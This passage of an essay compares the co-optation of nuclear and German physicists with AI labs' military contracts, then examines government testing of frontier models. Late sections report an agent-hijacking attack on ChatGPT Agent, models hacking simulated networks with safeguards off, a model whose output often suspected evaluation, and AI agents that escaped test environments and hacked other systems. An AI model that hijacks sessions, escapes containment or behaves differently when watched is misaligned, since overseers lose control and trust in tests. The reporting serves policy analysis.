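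Planck and Werner Heisenberg, a leading theoretical physicist, then looked for good physicists who were "Aryan" enough for the regime to accept. They wanted to rebuild their discipline, which Walker considers a natural and justifiable aim. But filling the posts on those terms made them appear to accept the dismissals.

The regime also found the label "apolitical" useful. After a Nazi physicist attacked Heisenberg as a "White Jew", Himmler ordered an investigation. Its report cleared Heisenberg as an "apolitical" scientist who was a good patriot and basically positive toward National Socialism, the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *Science and Ideology* (2017). Ball calls the physicists' apolitical stance a façade because they offered the regime nuclear power. *Mathematicians at War* says later writers have often portrayed such scientists as ideal brokers who could win autonomy for their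 field and keep their innocence.

The habit also exists in democracies. According to Wellerstein's book review *The myth of apolitical science*, prominent American scientists during the Cold War denounced the politicization of Soviet science while doing openly political work themselves, and saw no contradiction.

The case against neutrality can be put in four steps:

1. Governments, companies and universities organize and pay for technical work for purposes of their own, and the results give some people power over others.
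2. Anyone who does the work helps to serve those purposes, whether or not they share them.
3. Calling the work neutral keeps the purposes out of discussion, which favors whoever has already chosen them.
4. Calling it neutral is therefore a political act, and one that hides responsibility.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but the third is too general. Most people admire the neutrality of civil servants who carry out the policies of whichever party wins, and everyone knows the minister is responsible. Neutrality hides responsibility when nobody else clearly holds it, or when the people who claim to be neutral are also helping to make the decision. The German physicists are an example of the second case, because they courted the regime while treating politics as somebody else's business.

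Mehrtens concluded that "science must be politicized", which Walker considers perhaps his most controversial claim. Mehrtens wanted scientists to discuss openly who their work served, starting in their own workplaces. The claim sounds uncomfortably like Bieberbach's program, but Bieberbach wanted politics to decide what counted as good mathematics.

### Three answers about who should decide

The first answer is that a supplier should leave lawful uses to elected governments. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI lab. People who like Anthropic's two limits may not want an executive they distrust to have the same power. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Voters had no say in that decision, whatever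 its merits. An army also has to know in advance what its equipment will do, and there are so few frontier labs that it cannot quickly replace a model that refuses an order.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk, held that in a democracy the expert's role ends with measuring a risk, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). He saw technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of autocracy.

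A lab that defers for these reasons says openly who is responsible, so it is not guilty of irresponsible purity. Its position weakens if it also helps write the policy it defers to, as labs that advise the department on AI strategy may do. Secrecy is also a problem, because voters can't punish officials for a use they never hear about. Mehrtens noted that Planck and Prandtl accommodated the Nazi state partly by assuming that its policies were legal. American courts can strike down a policy, but only if somebody who knows about it has the right to sue.

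The second answer is that a supplier must refuse uses it judges unsafe or likely to violate rights. Evidence about reliability is a good reason to take this seriously. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how military AI fails when conditions change. For example, a model that learned to recognize targets in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

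Testing can make the problem worse. If engineers train a system on many landscapes but keep adjusting it to do well in trials in temperate Europe, it may lose some of its ability in the tropics. Commanders may trust its output too much, and neither they nor the engineers can fully inspect how the system produced it. A lab usually knows more about such faults than its customer.

The law also lags behind the technology. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US Army War College, found no binding standards for how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. One influential definition of autonomous weapons covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, so a treaty based on it would exempt nearly everything armies now use.

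Companies routinely decline customers. In its complaint, Anthropic claimed a constitutional right to tell the public and the government about the limitations of its services, as Beck (2026) reported in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

These arguments support different conclusions. The freedom to decline business allows a lab to refuse but doesn't oblige it to. A duty to refuse requires something like Mehrtens' view that people who do technical work share responsibility for its purposes. The argument from expertise covers only reliability. A lab's engineers can estimate how often a model will misclassify a bus as a tank, but they have no special insight into how much surveillance a free society should accept. They can bring their conscience to that question as any other citizen can, though they have far more power than most citizens.

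A lab that refuses can therefore also be guilty of irresponsible purity if it passes off a moral objection as an engineering problem. Anthropic mostly avoided this by objecting to weapons uses on grounds of reliability and to surveillance on grounds of rights.

Refusal may also achieve nothing. German physicists' responses to the purge ranged from Max Born's quiet departure to James Franck's public resignation. Walker finds them all ineffectual, because competent colleagues were ready to take the vacant posts. OpenAI was just as ready to take Anthropic's place. A lab that refuses alone will probably achieve little, but that doesn't justify doing work it thinks is wrong.

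The third answer is that legislatures should set the limits. A statute would bind the department whichever lab it used, and it would bind every supplier, so a lab with stricter rules would not lose business to a looser rival. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that meets two conditions. It must depend on machine learning that carries risks such as misidentifying targets, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human in charge. The second condition covers software that only recommends targets, which a contract clause forbidding a model to "independently direct" weapons does not cover.

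Congress has considered narrower limits. In 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to stop an AI system from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law in that Congress. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it.

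Of the three, legislators have the best claim to decide, even though they are slow, often lack technical knowledge and worry about restricting their own army while rivals do as they like. Democratic accountability is a much better argument for a vote in Congress than for a memorandum by a defense secretary. Where Congress has not acted, a lab may reasonably refuse, provided it does so before the sale and gives its real reasons, and the government may reasonably buy elsewhere.

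### Safety revisionism

Whoever decides how a model is used also needs a standard for what is safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI labs and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety engineering methods with looser ones that keep the old names. They argue that this makes it easier for militaries to adopt AI.

In the established approach, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then turn that level of risk into requirements for equipment. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He also proposed a much lower design target, though the two figures that Khlaaf and Myers West quote for it differ by a factor of ten.

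The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) is a common scale for how often a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. The last column below is a standard statistical estimate of how many consecutive trials must succeed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the level's upper limit.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Successful trials required |
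|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The trials have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a war. Engineers then assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target that society has already chosen. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reversed this order by using a safety case to help set a target. Anthropic's policy had "affirmative cases" for claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", but it did not quantify these claims or define them precisely.

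Labs also test what a model can do in general, while military evaluators are supposed to ask whether a system works for its mission without unacceptable risk. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design. An officer who hears familiar terms may assume that a model has met the standards those terms usually imply. A lab that sets its own threshold has in effect decided how many deaths are acceptable, which Starr thought was society's decision.

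The best reply is that a safety case needs a known use and setting, but a lab has to decide whether to release a general-purpose model before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. Failure rates are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because if one prompt in 30,000 gets past a filter, an attacker will look for that prompt and then use it every time. So it makes sense for a lab to ask first whether the model could give an attacker serious help.

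Khlaaf and Myers West concede that safety engineering can improve tests of capability, and that society may need years or decades to agree on thresholds. Their description of dangerous capabilities as speculative is much less convincing now, given what Anthropic's Mythos could do a year later.

This reply works for decisions about release, but not for a model in a targeting system. There, the military knows the use and the setting and already has its own safety standards, which the model must meet even if it does well on a general capability test.

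The evidence that revised terms have eased military adoption is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that took the capability-testing approach and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But they do not identify a purchase that an official approved because a lab had misused the term "safety case". Anthropic's argument from reliability also worked against adoption. Still, the department would have found it harder to dismiss a failure rate measured against an agreed threshold than a supplier's opinion.

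### Data that agencies can buy

Legal and safety concerns usually overlap for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that often hits the wrong people is also likely to break the laws of war. They diverge when a government agency lawfully buys personal data and asks a model to analyze all of it.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in a January 2021 memo that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought, and that its staff had received permission to search Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. Such searches are rare partly because staff need permission and partly because the analysis takes work, but an AI model does most of that work.

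Suppose an agency is looking for 1,000 dangerous people among 250 million, and its model is wrong about 1% of the people it assesses. The model will flag 990 of the dangerous people and about 2.5 million innocent ones. If its error rate falls to 0.01%, the upper limit for the strictest safety level, it will still flag about 25,000 innocent people, or 25 for every dangerous one. A perfect model would flag no innocent people, but the agency would still have a profile of everyone. A threshold based on failure rates can't measure the harm from surveillance that works, which increases as better engineering reduces the harm from mistakes.

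Under the first answer, the government decides because the analysis is lawful. But the only chamber of Congress to vote on the 2024 bill voted to restrict these purchases. A lab that defers to the government is mostly deferring to agency lawyers' reading of rules that predate the technology, rather than to a decision by voters.

A lab that refuses has no special expertise, and the agency can turn to a competitor or to a model that anyone can download. Refusal is still the more defensible choice while Congress has not decided. A lab that agreed would know that its model turns records already on sale into millions of profiles, even if it could say that it only processes those records. Mehrtens wrote that a Nazi bureaucrat who praised the neatness of his card index would horrify us. The lab's excuse would be similar, although the crimes are not comparable.

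On purchased data, OpenAI's amended contract currently gives Americans more protection than Congress has, but OpenAI and the department can amend it again without asking Congress or the people the data describes.

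## Influence from the inside

OpenAI could bargain over purchased data only because it had agreed to supply the Department of War. A lab that stays out does no harm itself, but it also gives up the chance to bargain. Planck's "tree in the wind" was an older version of this defense of taking part. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The state will get the capability anyway.
2. Careful participants change what the state does with it.
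3. That gain is larger than the damage to the participants' own commitments.
4. The participants will notice if this stops being true, and leave.

Lab leaders tend to stress the first two. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, describes the company as making "a calculated bet" that "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier". Both statements are about building AI, but labs reason the same way about selling it to armies. OpenAI defended its 2026 contract by saying it had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI.

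Critics compare today's AI experts to the physicists who worked on nuclear weapons. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, an essay on nuclear history and technology policy, lists habits the experts share with Cold War physicists, including arguing that only further work on dangerous systems can keep society safe. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the scientists who built the atomic bomb saw its dangers early but "felt impotent" to limit its use.

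American nuclear scientists are a good test of the four premises because they worked in a democracy, many had real misgivings, and historians can now read much of what they told the government in private.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The American bomb project began with the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start work. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, but very few of these unusually intelligent people stopped to reconsider when the original reason disappeared. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later testified that only when the bomb fell on Japan "did we start thinking about the moral implications"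 (hearing transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002).

The hydrogen bomb raised the same issue. In October 1945 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that if such a weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it." After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission had to advise President Truman on whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. In its memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission estimated that the weapon would obliterate 100 square miles or more.

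The commission asked its scientific advisers, who met under J. Robert Oppenheimer on October 29 and 30. The General Advisory Committee (1949) heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and all eight members present opposed developing the bomb. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it, because they believed the dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response.

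Truman overruled these advisers within three months, although insiders could hardly have been better placed. They had built the first bombs, the government had asked for their opinion, and several of them sat on other powerful committees.

Herbert York concluded 25 years later, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that their advice had been basically correct. He had reason to conclude the opposite, since he had been the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952 largely to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. But the quality of their advice did not help the advisers win, and the state got the weapon anyway. Soviet scientists were already working on their own version, though nobody knows how Stalin would have answered an American offer to renounce the weapon, because Truman never made one.

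In the same report, the committee recommended more effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use, so it was not trying to stop the arms race altogether. If Truman had taken its advice, the United States would have had a different nuclear arsenal, but probably still a large one.

Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, considered resigning after Truman's decision but served out their terms, which ended in 1952. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer later admitted that it was so "technically sweet" that he could no longer argue against it. Bethe had publicly opposed the bomb in 1950, but his colleague Garwin (2006) recalled in *The Secret Hans* that by the summer of 1951 Bethe was at Los Alamos helping to find out whether it could be built. In 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel that urged the government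 not to hold the first test, but the government held it that November.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his prewar ties to Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer confronted him with the 1949 statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement opposed the whole program, not only a crash effort. Rabi told the board that the hearing was unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period". The commission revoked the clearance on June 29, 1954, a day before it would have expired.

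If Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb, probably no one would have reopened his file. Two of the three members of the hearing board had found his conduct over the bomb disturbing, and the commission had cleared him in 1947 knowing most of the older material. The commission's majority did base its decision to revoke his clearance on his character and associations. Marsh, in *Oppenheimer*, a letter to *Science*, also denies that his views on the bomb were the reason, arguing that he had opposed only Teller's early design.

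Rabi had opposed the bomb in stronger language than Oppenheimer, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded him as chairman. Dissent alone therefore did not end an adviser's access. But it made an adviser with other weaknesses and powerful enemies much easier to remove, and most government advisers have at least one of these.

### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, studies the advisers who came to prominence after 1954. They include Bethe, Richard Garwin of IBM, and Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser. They helped create the field of arms control and were known as independent people who restrained the military from within. In *Strange Stability*, Wilson (2025) calls that kind of adviser "more fictional than real".

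Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a crisis, because the other could always retaliate. It implied putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette, in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, that strategists had wanted to protect these weapons before they began talking about stability. In his view, they often used the idea to justify policies they already favored, above all more research into better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as utopian and impossible to verify, which suited the organizations that paid them.

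Many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries with summer consulting for the Defense Department, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). Wilson's conference abstract *Hans Bethe, Nuclear Model* (2018) reports that Bethe counseled restraint in public and on official panels while contractors designing the American missile defense system paid him handsomely as a consultant. Bethe also consulted on ways to defeat such defenses.

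Wilson, quoted by Matias, calls the resulting policy the "doctrine of development without deployment". An adviser would oppose deploying a particular weapon but support the research behind it. This preserved the contractors' funding and the adviser's reputation for restraint.

In March 1968 Bethe and Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* against the government's planned missile defense system, and it made them famous as critics. In Wilson's account, as Matias retells it, their first draft supported the system, and the magazine's editors pushed them into opposing it. Wilson concludes that such scientists served "forces they claimed to control and even to oppose", some without noticing.

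Several people who knew the two men, or their field, objected strongly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had published an article by Wilson on the subject in January 2026, ran replies by the physicist Frank von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom. The nuclear historian Barton Bernstein gave the most detailed criticism of the evidence. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, made these objections among others:

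- In 1960 the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be valid arguments" for a missile defense program. Wilson dropped the "may".
- Wilson has Bethe recommending $335 million for missile defense that year. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.
- A 1965 panel report warned that deployment might be to the "long-term net disadvantage" of the United States, and Wilson's article left this out.
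- In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every US senator opposing the system, and told them in the same letter that he had helped to develop its concepts.
- Bernstein knows of no firm evidence that Garwin consulted for outside defense contractors after about 1952.

The objections about Garwin are persuasive, because he told a hundred senators about his weapons work and so was not hiding it. Bernstein is less persuasive about Bethe. He does not deny that contractors paid Bethe, and mainly objects to the assumption that the money shaped Bethe's views. That assumption is difficult to test. The government has since closed Bethe's papers, so researchers cannot check Wilson's reading of them.

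Wilson doesn't need to show that anyone was corrupt, however, because a sincere adviser who always recommends more research will be popular with people who sell research. In the 1980s the American Physical Society asked a group of physicists to assess the laser and particle-beam weapons in President Reagan's missile defense program. Most of them worked or consulted for organizations that the program funded, according to AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), a summary of a lecture by Wilson. Their 1987 report found that it would take another decade or more of research to tell whether the weapons would work. The group was independent enough to embarrass the program with this finding, which also implied ten more years of funding.

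### Restraint that insiders won

In the early Cold War, scientists on summer projects reshaped American defenses, sometimes against the military's wishes, according to Physics Today's *Scientists, Security, and Lessons from the Cold War*. Missile defense is the best evidence of scientists' influence. Scientific advisers and others inside the government successfully opposed the first two major systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, as described in *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of a 1974 book by Joel Primack and von Hippel, who favored scientists speaking out.

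The insiders' success ended in 1967, when the Johnson administration approved a third system, Sentinel. Another chapter of *Advice and Dissent* reports that officials then misrepresented the confidential advice they had received about how well Sentinel and its successor would work. The advisers were bound to secrecy, so their names lent credibility to a program that many of them doubted.

People outside the government did more to change the result. A scientist in Seattle found that at least seven of the first ten Sentinel sites were very close to population centers, and a local congressman put the finding in the Congressional Record. Residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. President Nixon moved the system away from the cities in 1969, and in 1972 he signed a treaty that limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each. In Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin,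 1928-2025*, von Hippel credits public opposition with forcing Nixon to negotiate.

The critics still needed people with inside knowledge. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigned against missile defense for decades. In its *Memories of Dick Garwin*, one of its physicists recalls that Garwin's name on a paper "inoculated" it against the charge that its authors had not seen the secret data. Insiders seem to have had the most influence when they made their views public and opponents were organized and ready to use them.

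The 1972 treaty fits Wilson's formula fairly well, because it restricted deployment and let the United States and the Soviet Union go on testing interceptors at agreed ranges. Both countries also kept adding warheads to their missiles, partly to overwhelm defenses that each feared the other would build. But the treaty went beyond the formula by banning the development and testing, as well as the deployment, of defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. The arms controllers had helped to stop missile defenses that a powerful industry wanted to sell, and the treaty lasted for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

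The 1963 test ban is a weaker example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that early that year the American and Soviet governments disagreed only on the number of inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a treaty that allowed testing underground, where the United States went on to conduct most of the nuclear tests in its history. People everywhere breathed in less fallout, which was a large benefit, but the weapons laboratories continued much as before. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, Wiesner had once hoped for a more ambitious, comprehensive system of controls that would correct the arms race over time.

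These cases give some support to the claim that careful participants change what the state does. The participants changed the form and location of weapons more often than they stopped them, and their biggest success came after some of them had publicly broken with the administration.

### A break-even example

Whether such gains justify taking part depends on what would happen otherwise. The example below uses invented numbers and an arbitrary unit of harm.

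Suppose an army is about to adopt an AI system for selecting targets, and a careful lab's version would cause 90 units of harm. If the lab takes part, it has a 10% chance of persuading the army to adopt a rule that prevents 40 units, so its influence prevents 4 units on average. Taking part also adds 8 units of harm, because the lab loosens other commitments and lends the project its reputation. The expected total harm if it joins is 90 − 4 + 8, or 94 units.

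| If the lab refuses | Total harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| An equally reliable supplier takes over and seeks no limits | 90 | Refuse |
| A less careful supplier takes over, and its system causes 100 | 100 | Join |
| The less careful supplier takes over with a 50% chance; otherwise the army keeps its older methods, which cause 60 | 80 | Refuse |

In the first row, influence alone has to justify joining, and the lab would need a 20% chance of changing the rule for the benefit to equal the downside. In the last row, it should join only if the chance of a less careful replacement is above 85%. A lab that says "someone else will do it" therefore needs to be quite sure of that and to show that the replacement would be worse, because joining achieves nothing if an equally careful lab would make the same compromises.

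In the second row, the lab should stay even if its influence falls to zero, because the total would be 98, still below 100. Fear of a bad replacement can therefore keep a lab in a partnership long after it has lost hope of influence. The lab would have reason to leave only if the figure for compromise rose above 10.

Every lab can make this calculation about its rivals, and most believe they are the careful one. If they all join for that reason, the army gets several suppliers, none with much bargaining power. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours in 2026, which supports the claim that the state would get the capability anyway. But OpenAI also negotiated some limits of its own, so it was not simply an unscrupulous replacement.

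The people who estimate these numbers usually want the contract, and small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer. The example also leaves out how a refusal would affect everyone else. A public refusal might encourage other labs or prompt Congress to act, but it might just as well lead the army to avoid suppliers that raise ethical objections.

### How co-optation works

People can be co-opted without changing sides or becoming insincere, so the premise that they will notice and leave is the weakest of the four.

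Influence from the inside usually begins with gradual concessions. Bethe went from opposing the hydrogen bomb to checking whether it was possible, which an honest opponent could see as a way to prove that it wasn't. Each step looks small compared with the previous one, and nobody asked Bethe in 1950 to accept everything he had accepted by the time the bomb was tested in 1952.

Advisers also come to depend on access, which the state can withdraw. Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973, probably in part because Garwin had criticized his programs in public. In 2019 the Pentagon's research office dropped JASON, a group of elite scientists who advised it each summer, after paying for its studies for 17 years. The group's chair told POGO, in *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, "I had no insight this was coming". An adviser who knows this can happen will save objections for important occasions,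 and may never find one that seems important enough. The physicist Ralph Lapp avoided this problem by cutting all his ties to government projects. He was then free to attack missile defense, as Time's *Nuclear Weapons ABM Dangers* reported, but he no longer saw what the insiders saw.

People find it hardest to notice changes in what they themselves consider realistic. Officials listen to objections about cost and performance, so advisers learn to make those. But Dissent's *Missile Defense* points out that someone who opposes missile defense only because it won't work has conceded that a working system would be good. When the technology improves, that person has no objection left. AI labs that object to autonomous weapons for being unreliable, as Anthropic did, face this problem sooner than the physicists did because AI improves much faster.

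These changes reinforce each other. Advisers who make a concession gain access, learn which objections officials will consider, and then see the next concession as common sense. Meanwhile, the state needs them less. Physics Today attributes the scientists' declining influence in the 1960s partly to the military's growing in-house expertise. Advisers may therefore have the most bargaining power at the beginning, when they are tempted to save it for later.

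Garwin's career shows that none of this is inevitable. He advised the government for decades and kept his clearances while criticizing one administration after another. He also had a secure job at IBM, so he did not depend on any particular advisory post. Few small companies with one large government customer have that kind of independence.

### Warning signs to fix in advance

People inside a partnership are badly placed to judge it, so before joining they should decide what would make them leave. The nuclear cases suggest five signs to watch for.

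| Warning sign | What the lab writes down before signing |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts on its advice | The decisions it hopes to change, and how long it will wait |
| Concessions add up | Its original limits, so that staff compare each new draft with those and not with the last draft |
| Leaving becomes too expensive | The largest share of revenue it will take from the customer, and a plan for handing over the work |
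| Officials misuse its name | Its right to correct them in public |
| Only technical objections remain | The uses it would oppose even if the system worked perfectly |

The exact thresholds matter less than their dates. A lab that gives itself two years to change a decision may have chosen the wrong period, but it can't later claim it meant five. Someone whose salary and clearance don't depend on the contract should check the list. For classified work, that person also needs a clearance, which the customer can refuse or revoke. If the customer refuses, the lab learns something useful before it signs anything.

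Anthropic had a partial version of such a list. In February 2026 it stopped at its two remaining limits, despite the considerable harm to the company. But it had no public rule about how many other limits it could give up first. If staff had compared its terms that winter with those of June 2024, they would have seen how much it had already conceded.

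## Government as a source of safety

Dealings with a government can also strengthen a lab's safety commitments. Officials hold classified knowledge about weapons that a lab needs in order to recognize a dangerous answer from a model, and legislatures can make a lab's promises legally binding. Some lab leaders say that competing labs can slow down together only if the government allows it. But the public bodies that test models have little power. Labs have also cited the lack of regulation as a reason for loosening their safety frameworks.

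### How a government tests a model

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US institute now called CAISI examine their major new models before and after release. A lab can give testers the product customers get, or it can switch off the filters and refusals so that testers see what the underlying model can do. Without the second option, testers can't easily tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or its safeguards are hiding it.

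The testers also have to know what a dangerous answer looks like. A lab cannot work this out alone for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant information is secret by law. From 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, test Claude for such knowledge. The agency then drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a filter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons in a set of artificial prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The filter probably does worse with real users, whose questions are less predictable.

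When testers find a weakness, they report it privately, the lab repairs it, and the testers try again. In 2025 the US center, under its earlier name CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates software for its user. The testers found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combination could let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also received more than a dozen reports from the UK's AI Security Institute on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

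These repairs are the most direct evidence that a partnership can make a model safer. They also demanded little sacrifice from OpenAI, which had strong commercial reasons to fix a flaw that exposed its customers' accounts. A finding that required OpenAI to delay a release would be a harder test of the partnership.

The last step is to decide what to publish. Full details of an attack would help criminals, but outsiders can't judge the work from a one-line summary. The UK institute publishes a good deal, but CAISI no longer does, so American labs may be fixing problems that the public will never hear about.

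### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its clearest numbers come from tests in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network. One of these attacks takes 32 steps. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

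OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defenses. Digital Today reported that on the hardest of the institute's separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on one task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

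On December 1, 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two newer OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, but nobody was defending it, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what somebody could do with a stolen or unfiltered copy against a company that wasn't watching its network.

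OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. The institute's findings support the "Critical" rating OpenAI has since given both models.

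The institute's assessment is useful because a lab normally sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models against them. But in this case the institute agreed with OpenAI. If it had found a model more dangerous than the lab admitted, it could have published the finding or told ministers, but the lab could still have released the model.

A private company can also do much of this work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the same two generations of OpenAI models. The success rate on its "hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Governments don't have the near-monopoly on knowledge about hacking that they have on knowledge about nuclear weapons.

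Tests of how a model behaves are less reliable than tests of what it can do. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the output of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when its output refers to a possible test, the test result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and government testers have no secret knowledge that solves this problem.

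### Which promises became law

The voluntary commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific than the earlier White House ones. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February and to say which risks they would find intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge but could not enforce it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

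Legislators took up the easier half of the Seoul pledge, the promise to publish frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as rules that have begun to require this, and credits voluntary policies, including its own, with helping to shape them. That claim is fair, since legislators found it easier to require a document that several labs already had.

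Under SB 53, a lab must follow its published framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can therefore be fined for quietly breaking a commitment, but not for openly withdrawing it. Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so much of its better-known policy remains voluntary.

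The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

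The Commission may use these powers soon. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers told Euronews that the act exempts research, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission's powers begin only after the stage at which these incidents happened.

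In the United States, federal policy still favors voluntary measures. When the six companies signed their accord with Trump in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

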